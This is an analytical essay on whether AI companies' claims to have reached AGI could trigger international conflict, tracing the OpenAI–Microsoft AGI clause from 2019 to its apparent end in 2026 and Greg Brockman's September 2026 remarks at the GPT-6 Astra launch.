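# Company Declarations of AGI as Possible Triggers of International Conflict

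## Why a company's claim to have built AGI could matter to other states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, openly aim to build it. Money has also depended on the term. Under a contract that ran in various versions from 2019 to 2026, the arrival of AGI would have changed the rights of OpenAI and its largest backer, Microsoft. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said publicly that AGI had arrived.

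Some researchers who study war and deterrence think AGI could upset the balance of power between states, especially between the United States and China. If they are right, a company's claim to have built AGI matters to foreign ministries and military planners as well as to investors. How seriously they should take the claim depends first on what the company means by "AGI".

### Two definitions of AGI

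One of the earliest definitions of AGI comes from a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. It describes AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems need not be conscious, but they must be able to replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. Gubrud thought that people, more than materials or technology, limit how fast a state can arm. They tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight in senseless wars. A state that replaced them could have a war machine that ran itself and went into action on command.

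OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses a different measure, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not mention military capability. In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

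OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Gubrud's requires it only to match people but to be usable almost everywhere. Suppose a company builds a system that does most paid jobs, from bookkeeping to drug design, better than the people who now hold them, but that anyone can badly mislead by planting false data. Bookkeepers seldom face an opponent who does this on purpose, but intelligence analysts and battle planners face one all the time. The system would therefore meet OpenAI's definition and fail Gubrud's, and the company could truthfully announce AGI even though the system gave foreign militaries little new to fear on the battlefield.

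There are many other definitions of AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a five-level scale from Google DeepMind on which the chatbots of 2023 already counted as "emerging" AGI. It also lists two purely economic tests, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%. Companies also change how much they emphasise AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 gave AGI less weight than the Charter had.

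The confusion extends to specialists in international security. RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned five papers on AGI and let each author define the term. The resulting collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), gives dates that lie decades apart. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller, who counts a system as AGI only if it can also improve itself, did not expect one before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. James Fearon's definition was broad enough to include systems already on the market. The dates differ partly because of different guesses about the technology, but Kreps also blames the ambiguity of the term.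 A government that hears a company say "we have AGI" has to work out which meaning the company intends.

### From a shift in power to a reason to strike

The worry about war has three steps, starting with the expectation that AGI will change which states are strong. Gubrud argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate and that fully automated military production would undo it, because each rival would feel pressure to start building up first. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) described two ways AGI could shift power between states. It might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind, or it might work more slowly, by favouring the states that adopt it best. The literature calls the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage,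 a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others.

Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state able to destroy several of its attacker's cities stays dangerous to invade or blackmail, however good the attacker's drones are. Disarming such a state in one strike would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Even perfect missile defence would not fully protect the attacker, since the weaker side could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. This seems a strong argument against conquest, but a leader who has not accepted it may still panic. Mueller argues in the same collection that what decision-makers believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it is or what it would do. A government that believes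 AGI will be decisive can therefore become alarmed even if that belief is wrong.

A state that fears a coming shift in power may want to fight before it happens. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is a first strike made because the rival's own attack seems about to begin. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. Brundage, for instance, uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to keep another state from ever acquiring a threatening AI capability, which is preventive by this definition. A preventive attack does not have to look like a war. Mueller's list of methods includes missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers.

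In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting it. When an American company announces AGI, the US government might therefore be more tempted to attack than the governments of countries that are behind.

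The third step is timing, because even a frightened state has to choose when to attack. If it attacks a programme that is still years from success, it suffers the full harm of a conflict to remove a distant threat. If it waits until the rival has AGI and has put it to use, it may be too late. It therefore needs some sign that the time to act is near. Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that it will get one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain, to emerge through a thousand small steps and unevenly across fields, with "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". He thinks this favours calm, but adds that things could change if a single, profound threshold did appear. On his account, the lack of a clear sign is one of the things now holding states back, so anything that looked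 like a clear sign would deserve attention.

### Why AGI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. Within days an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific, and in September President Truman announced the explosion publicly. Soviet leaders could hide their laboratories, but a nuclear explosion leaves debris in the air or sends shock waves through the ground. Other states can measure both, so they can learn the date of an explosion without having to trust the government responsible for it.

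AI development leaves some traces too. Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips a country has, and large data centres are hard to conceal. Brundage thinks such traces could support a system of inspections. But they reveal the size of the effort and very little about its results. Kreps points out that the important progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, which can't be counted the way missiles can. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, describes two opposite mistakes an observer could make. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. Something close to the second mistake had already happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company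 DeepSeek released a model developed for far less money than its American competitors' models, and senior US policymakers said they were surprised.

Better spying would solve only part of this problem. The Soviet physicists at the test site knew at once whether their bomb had worked. Engineers at an AI company can have every measurement of their system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they disagree about the definition or about effects that nobody has yet seen. A spy who stole all of the company's files might therefore still not learn whether the system is AGI. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an introduction to RAND's work on the subject, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that people care about AGI because of its expected impact,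 but that this impact depends on how society uses a system after release, so a system can be meaningfully called AGI only in retrospect. They treat nuclear weapons as an "anti-analogy" for AGI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar argument about superintelligence. It says that the gap between the two sides' capabilities is what counts, because no threshold gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week early.

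A company's declaration might signal to other states that AGI has been built, because it has a date and a named source, and every government can hear it at the same time. Unlike with a nuclear test, however, other governments could not check the claim without relying on the company.

American planners have rehearsed for such a claim. Mitre opened his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers on demand. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a crisis exercise built around a similar event. Participants advising a fictional US president first received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold it called AGI and wanted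 government support.

The participants in the exercise found that they had to judge the company's technical claim for themselves, and they wanted the government to be able to make such judgements quickly. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each of them defined AGI. Those who believed that the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercise is limited as evidence about war because the company was on the participants' own side. A government assessing a claim by a rival state's company would have less access to the facts and more reason to suspect deception.

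### Four kinds of declaration

People use the one word "declaration" for acts that differ a good deal in who performs them and why.

- A company can give notice under a contract. Its audience is the other party, its purpose is to change who owes what to whom, and it need not publish anything. The OpenAI–Microsoft agreement provided for a declaration of this sort.
- Outside experts can deliver a verdict. From October 2025 the same agreement required an independent panel to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. Experts may see evidence that foreign governments cannot, but they answer the question that the contract puts to them, which may have little to do with military power.
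- An executive can make a remark in public, as OpenAI's president did in September 2026. This takes no procedure and no agreed definition, and the speaker may have shares to sell or staff to recruit.
- A government can make an official finding. Its intelligence services can test the claim against a definition that fits security, and the finding commits the state in a way that no company can. The participants in the RAND exercises were groping towards a judgement of this kind.

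A foreign government should probably weigh these very differently, but it may not manage to if all it sees on the day is a headline saying that someone has declared AGI.

### Three readings of a declaration

A company's declaration could become a focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so. Governments that cannot agree on what AGI is might still treat a famous announcement as the moment when it began, and open talks or tighten controls from that date. They could do this even if none of them thought the announcement accurate, as long as each expected the others to act on it.

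A declaration might instead make conflict more likely in two ways, which call for different evidence. It could give a rival state a motive to attack, if that state believed the claim and concluded that it had little time left to act. It could also serve as a casus belli, an event that a state cites to justify going to war, even if the state's own analysts did not believe the claim. A government that already wanted to seize territory or wreck a competitor's data centres might use the declaration as an excuse.

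Finally, governments might dismiss the claim as marketing. AI companies compete for customers, capital and staff, and claiming to have reached AGI may help them attract all three. Officials who see the claim this way would leave it to investors and the press.

The September 2026 statement lets us compare these readings with events. If it served as a marker, governments on more than one side should have tied their measures to it. If it gave states a motive to attack, we would expect military alerts, sabotage or a sudden increase in intelligence work, though much of that would stay secret for years. If it served as an excuse, officials would cite it in speeches to justify threats or force. If governments saw it as marketing, it should have produced little beyond commentary. Governments need not all have reacted alike, and the same government can dismiss a claim in private but keep the quotation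 for later use.

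## How the OpenAI–Microsoft contract turned AGI into a trigger, 2019–2026

In 2019 OpenAI needed more computing power than it could pay for, and Microsoft agreed to fund it. In return Microsoft got the right to sell products built on OpenAI's technology, as long as that technology fell short of AGI. The terms that would change each side's rights once OpenAI reached AGI became known as the AGI clause. The companies rewrote them in 2023 and again in October 2025, and seem to have dropped them in April 2026. The effect of a declaration depended on the version in force, because each version differed from the others in at least one of four ways: who could declare AGI, what test the system had to pass, who could object, and what Microsoft stood to lose.

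### The 2019 licence for "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI said in July 2019 that it could have covered its costs by building a product, but that this would have changed its focus. It chose instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison begins his history of the clause, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), with this announcement. He points out that two companies whose contract depends on the arrival of AGI need a concrete way to tell when it has arrived.

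In the same announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that could master a field of study as well as the world's leading experts, and more fields than any one person. The contract set a lower standard, but its wording stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement copied almost word for word the Charter's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A system that kept accounts, answered telephones and drafted leases slightly better than the people who do that work now might meet that definition without being a world expert in anything. The definition is also ambiguous, since "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system may outperform the average worker at a task years before it outperforms the best one.

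The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent decided when the company had reached AGI. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, says in his *Complaint* that the board alone made this decision and that Microsoft had no vote (Musk, 2024). Most of the directors had no financial stake in the company. Musk describes this as a safeguard meant to make them put the public ahead of profit.

Outsiders have read the contract in two ways on what Microsoft would lose if AGI were declared. OpenAI's website, quoted in a second complaint by Musk's lawyers that appears in HackerNoon's *OpenAI Sued by Elon Musk for Violating Non-Profit Charter*, described AGI as "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". (IP is intellectual property, here the models, the code and the methods behind them.) On a narrow reading, Microsoft would have kept the models it already had and lost only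 its claim to the AGI system and its successors. On Willison's broader reading, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. The website fits the narrow reading better, since it also said that the licences applied only to pre-AGI technology. So does a November 2023 interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was confident that Microsoft could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared, because it had all the rights it needed.

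Accounts differ on why Microsoft accepted these terms. The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* reports that Microsoft executives had few reservations about signing away the rights to AGI in 2019, because people in the industry regarded it as a fantasy. Futurism, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that some executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed because it was so far behind in AI.

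### The $100 billion test of 2023

In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and the two companies signed a new, unpublished agreement. In December 2024 The Information described the agreement's test for AGI, using documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. That maximum was about $100 billion, according to the documents.

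The $100 billion figure makes sense because OpenAI had promised its investors returns only up to a cap, with the rest going to the non-profit. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which was evidence in the Musk trial, projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the same sum as a target in Microsoft's planning documents. Microsoft's share therefore probably accounted for most of the $100 billion.

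Willison quotes a fictional story that the financial columnist Matt Levine wrote in 2023. OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return, cuts ties with them and goes back to working for humanity. The investors are furious but have no legal recourse. Under the 2019 terms the outcome might have been worse for them, because the board could have declared AGI before OpenAI had earned anything. The profit test protected investors against this by letting them keep their rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay them in full.

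That is reasonable for investors to want, but it is a poor definition of AGI. Creative Collaboration's *What is AGI?* (2025) objects that the threshold "conflates commercial success with cognitive capability". Profit depends on prices, costs, competitors and regulators, not only on what a system can do. A company with a popular search engine and a strong advertising business could earn $100 billion from software that nobody would call generally intelligent. A far more capable system might earn very little if competitors soon released equally good ones and drove the price down to the cost of electricity. A system that a government took over for secret military work might never earn a profit, though it is the kind that would most worry other governments.

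The test also depended on a forecast. It required systems with the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone had to estimate the future income from a new product, and an optimist and a pessimist could differ by many years on when the test was met. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the contract had required profits already earned, OpenAI could hardly have met the test before the 2030s, whatever it built.

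The published accounts disagree on how the profit test fitted into the contract. The Decoder describes it as an addition to the older definition, so a system had to outperform people at most valuable work and also be able to generate the required profits. Futurism treats "sufficient AGI", its name for the profit threshold, as a separate declaration that OpenAI could make. The accounts of Microsoft's access also differ. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, but The Information later wrote that a decision by OpenAI's board could cut off that access.

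The threshold may not have stayed at $100 billion either. A footnote in the January 2023 memo described a 20% annual increase in the investors' cap from 2025, which would roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. If the AGI threshold followed that cap, it would also have risen 20% a year, for reasons unrelated to technology.

### Musk asks a court to find that GPT-4 was AGI

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in a San Francisco court. Among other things, he asked the court to find that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same finding about Q*, an unreleased system that outsiders knew only from a Reuters report, and about OpenAI's other next-generation models. If the court had agreed, it would have legally recognised a system as AGI without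 a declaration from OpenAI and against the company's wishes.

Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI consisted mostly of exam results and a paper by Microsoft's own researchers. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a verbal test for graduate school applicants, and 77% on an exam for wine waiters. The researchers had written that one could reasonably view it as an early but "still incomplete" version of AGI. Exams, however, cover a small part of what people do for a living. Musk's case on Q* was weaker still, since he conceded that it was not clear what Q* was.

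Musk's argument about the board was better. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, who returned four days later after pressure from Microsoft and others, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had hand-picked their replacements, that the new directors knew too little about AI to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft now had an observer at board meetings. He compared AGI to "tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, which is always a day away, and argued that such a board would have every reason to delay finding that OpenAI had reached it.

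Testimony from the 2026 trial partly supports this argument. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates for the new board because of their links to Microsoft's competitors, and had suggested another who later joined it. He added that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. This falls short of hand-picking the board, but Nadella had helped decide who sat on it, and Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if the board found that OpenAI had reached AGI.

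No court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. When Musk v. OpenAI came to trial, the remaining claims were unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust (Quartz, 2026), none of which required a finding about AGI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and kept both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. The parties also used the term inconsistently. In its answer to Musk's claims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out the autonomy and economically valuable work that its contract with Microsoft required.

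The 2019 agreement became a public exhibit at the trial, so anyone can now check its definition of AGI. The $100 billion test is part of the later agreement, and the main source for it is still The Information's account of the investor documents.

### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 the clause had become a serious problem for Microsoft, which had built products such as its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models and wanted the clause removed. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI-Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark.

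According to Futurism, OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. This would have been a stretch, because programming is one occupation and the 2019 definition required a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would have had to argue that a system able to write any software could soon do most other jobs too, a prediction that reasonable people dispute.

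Microsoft's known way of objecting was to sue, which could have taken years. The court would have faced much the same question that Musk had raised, but with OpenAI now arguing that it had built AGI and Microsoft arguing that it had not. Nobody outside the two companies could have taken either side's technical opinion at face value, because each stood to gain or lose billions of dollars. A foreign government would have had the same difficulty. If OpenAI had declared AGI in the summer of 2025, the declaration might have meant that its researchers had made a breakthrough or that its lawyers had found a way out of an inconvenient contract.

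### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies announced a settlement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI kept the right to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* described this as one of the most important changes, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI.

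The new terms also made a declaration much less dangerous for Microsoft. The table sets out the terms that depended on AGI.

| Subject | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has exclusive rights | Microsoft keeps rights through 2032, including to post-AGI models with "appropriate safety guardrails", but they are no longer exclusive |
| Confidential research methods | Microsoft has rights through 2030 at the latest | Microsoft's rights end as soon as the panel verifies AGI |
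| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Azure loses its exclusivity |
| Revenue | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share | The revenue-sharing agreement ends once the panel verifies AGI |
| AGI that Microsoft develops using OpenAI's IP | Limits on computing power apply | The limits apply only before a declaration |

Under the change in the first row, Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models for years after AGI arrived, whereas the 2019 terms had given it no claim to AGI.

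After a verdict, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's research, which the companies defined as the confidential methods for developing models. The research included models that OpenAI built only for research or for its own staff. It did not include the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or the code for running and adjusting them, all of which Microsoft would have kept. Microsoft could therefore have gone on running and selling OpenAI's products, but it could no longer have seen how OpenAI was making the next ones, or any powerful system that OpenAI chose not to release.

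Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI itself, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before a declaration, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. The companies described these limits as far above the scale of the leading models of the day. The panel was to check OpenAI's declarations, but the announcement included no similar check on Microsoft, so Microsoft could presumably have built AGI with another partner and announced it without consulting any experts.

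The deal's other terms did not depend on AGI. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI could release some models with open weights and develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft got no rights to its consumer hardware. OpenAI could also offer its models to American national security customers on any cloud. A foreign intelligence service might have been more interested in that last term than in the AGI clause, because it affected what the US government could use.

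The companies published very little about how the panel would work. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, they had not named its members, given its criteria or defined AGI, and Altman and Nadella gave no definition or timeline in a joint podcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* compared this with OpenAI's aim of having a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, which Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would define when the time came.

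The announcement also left out how the panel would work. The companies did not say who would choose or pay the experts, and experts they picked together would be less independent than experts a court appointed. They did not say whether the panel could test a system itself or would have to rely on OpenAI's own results. They set no public deadline for a verdict and described no appeal. Nor did they explain what would happen if the panel refused to verify a declaration, for instance whether OpenAI could resubmit the same system six months later.

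The missing deadline mattered because the announcement used different wording for different rights. The revenue share would last until the panel *verified* AGI, while the limits on Microsoft's computing power applied until OpenAI *declared* it. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last simply "until" AGI. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had taken until December to verify it. Microsoft would have kept receiving its share of revenue all year, while the computing limits would have lapsed in January. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would have been free to sell its models through Amazon in the meantime, though the contract may have settled the point.

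### What a foreign government could have learned from a verdict

There is no public sign that the panel ever judged a case. If it had confirmed a declaration by OpenAI in early 2026, analysts in Beijing would have learned that outside experts had looked at some evidence and agreed that the system met the contract's definition. This would have been stronger evidence than an executive's remark, if the experts were well known and had no stake in the result. The analysts could also have looked for practical effects. OpenAI might have started to offer its models on other clouds, and the payments to Microsoft would have stopped. As a listed company, Microsoft would probably have had to tell its shareholders about a loss of that size. Such effects would have confirmed that both companies accepted the verdict, though the experts could still have been wrong.

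The analysts would have learned much less about military power, which the panel had no reason to consider if it used the Charter's definition. The verdict would not have shown how far OpenAI was ahead of Google or Chinese laboratories, how many copies of the system it could run, or whether the US armed forces had access to it. The verdict's date would also have been a poor guide to when OpenAI first had the system, because OpenAI could have used it internally for months before declaring anything, and the panel would then have needed time to decide.

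A refusal would have been harder to interpret, because without a published explanation outsiders could not have told whether the panel had found that the system failed the definition or only that OpenAI had not supplied enough evidence. The absence of a verdict would have been the least informative outcome, since the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI could have had AGI without declaring it. The panel also had no authority over Anthropic, Google or any company in China. A government that waited for the panel before concluding that AGI existed could have still been waiting after several other companies had built it.

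A suspicious government might also have doubted the panel's independence. Both companies were American, and the same agreement made it easier for OpenAI to sell to American security agencies. Officials who already believed that Washington and the AI companies worked together could have taken a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI as a boast, or suspected a cover-up if the panel found that it hadn't. Publishing the panel's rules, its members' names and an explanation of its decision would have answered some of these doubts, but the companies had no commercial reason to do so because they had designed the panel to settle a dispute between themselves.

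### The end of the clause in April 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the October terms still held. In it OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved AGI were unchanged. The companies still did not publish the definition.

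Two months later they changed the terms again. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same text on their own websites. Under the amended agreement:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they will normally appear first on Azure.
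- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".
- Microsoft stops paying a share of revenue to OpenAI.

The text does not mention AGI or the panel, or state that the clause is over. Observers inferred that the clause had ended from the third item. Under the October terms, a verdict by the panel would have ended the revenue share, but it can no longer do so if the payments continue regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do. Willison concluded that the phrase effectively announced that the clause was dead, though he added "as far as I can tell". The Verge drew the same conclusion that day.

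The other items support them. Microsoft's exclusive rights had been due to end with AGI, but Microsoft had now given them up, so a declaration could not take them away. The licence to models and products already ran through 2032 with or without AGI. The remaining item is Microsoft's rights to research methods. Under the October terms, these were to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and the April text does not mention them. The unpublished contract could in principle still end these rights when AGI is verified. This seems unlikely, because the companies would have to keep the panel just for one right that was due to expire anyway, and Brockman later said that no contractual trigger remained.

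*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news article on the deal, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, and GeekWire cites a report by The Information that payments under the new deal will stop at $38 billion. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft accepted a capped but predictable income in place of one that might have been larger but that an outside panel could have ended at any time. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early in return for a limit on its total payments.

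### Who gained from declaring early, late or never

Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft was best off if nobody ever declared AGI. The non-profit board had a reason to declare early, since a declaration would have kept OpenAI's most powerful technology out of a commercial licence. But offending Microsoft was risky. According to Musk's complaint, in November 2023 Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its promised $10 billion, and OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's cloud. A board that believed it had AGI might well have waited to declare it until OpenAI could fund itself.

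The profit test of 2023 pushed a valid declaration further into the future. It also made a declaration less harmful to Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when OpenAI could pay the full return. In 2025, however, OpenAI could gain by threatening an early declaration, because it wanted Microsoft's support for its new corporate structure and Microsoft wanted the clause removed. An actual declaration would have led to a lawsuit that OpenAI might have lost, but threatening one carried little risk and gave Microsoft a reason to settle. Reports from that summer that OpenAI's executives believed AGI was close are therefore weak evidence of how close it was, even if the executives were sincere.

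The October 2025 terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to seek a verdict that it had reached AGI, because verification would have ended Microsoft's share of its revenue. If that revenue had reached $50 billion a year, a 20% share would have cost OpenAI $10 billion a year. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it might have recovered some $2.7 billion of the lost $10 billion through the higher value of its stake, but it would still have preferred no verdict. A declaration would have benefited Microsoft in one small way, by lifting the limits on the computing power it could use with OpenAI's IP.

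The panel made a premature declaration less attractive to OpenAI, because a rejection would have been embarrassing and would have left the payments in place. OpenAI also had a reason not to wait too long, since each year of delay meant another year of payments. These incentives were probably the healthiest of any version of the contract, because they favored declaring AGI once OpenAI could convince outsiders.

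Under the published terms of the April 2026 amendment, an AGI declaration by OpenAI no longer has any financial effect on either company under the contract. Foreign governments therefore no longer have to suspect that OpenAI is declaring AGI to escape its obligations to Microsoft. But OpenAI's executives can now make the claim in an interview without facing a panel or a lawsuit from their largest backer, and they still have reason to impress customers, investors and recruits. Brockman made his claim five months after the amendment.

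## What company leaders have said about reaching AGI

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It can write software, help prove new mathematical results and operate ordinary computer programs much as a person would. At the launch press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had reached AGI.

### What Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra

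Reporters quoted different parts of the briefing. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Fried (2026) reports that Brockman said of the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, Forlini (2026) quotes a more cautious remark, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Brockman added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, although he had once expected a single big moment. His plainest statement, "I think we're there", comes from the Washington Post and is relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Brockman also said he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

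Asked at a briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not answer yes or no. He said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, since the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was gone, and that it had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

Brockman had already used the phrase "AGI era" before the launch, when he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that "we're into the AGI era now". He was less sure which model had begun it, and thought it might be Astra, the model before it or the one after. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, had said in a podcast, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), that he thought society might have crossed into an AGI era without fully noticing.

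Brockman offered no definition of AGI, but his reasons suggest one. He had earlier put OpenAI only 80% of the way there because its models were smart but "not fully connected to the world", as quoted in techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. Astra's main new feature was computer use, which Brockman described to Stratechery as almost a universal connector, because it lets a model work in any program a person can use. If the models were already smart enough and lacked only a way to act, computer use would supply much of what was missing. This implied definition is easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's Charter, because a system may fill in every field of an accounting program without being a better accountant than the person it replaces.

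### A personal opinion given at a company event

Brockman's statement was an executive's public remark, not a formal declaration. He gave no notice under a contract, and no panel examined the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Astra as "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model" but mentions AGI only in the names of tests. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that Brockman spoke "for me personally" and did not make the claim on OpenAI's behalf.

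An OpenAI co-founder chose "Welcome to the AGI era" as his last words to reporters when he presented the company's most important product of the year. The statement is probably best described as semi-official, because OpenAI got the headline without having to defend the claim as its own.

News coverage soon left out Brockman's qualifications. By 6 September, Kagi News (2026), a service that summarises other outlets' reports, was reporting that OpenAI itself had said Astra had crossed the AGI threshold. It added the definition of AGI from OpenAI's Charter, while Constantin's article used another of the company's definitions, systems "generally smarter than humans". Readers of the two reports would have understood Brockman's claim differently.

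Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the question only days before on a podcast, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said, "I don't think it matters", and that it had no significance at all. He preferred to talk about a continuous ramp towards superintelligence. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

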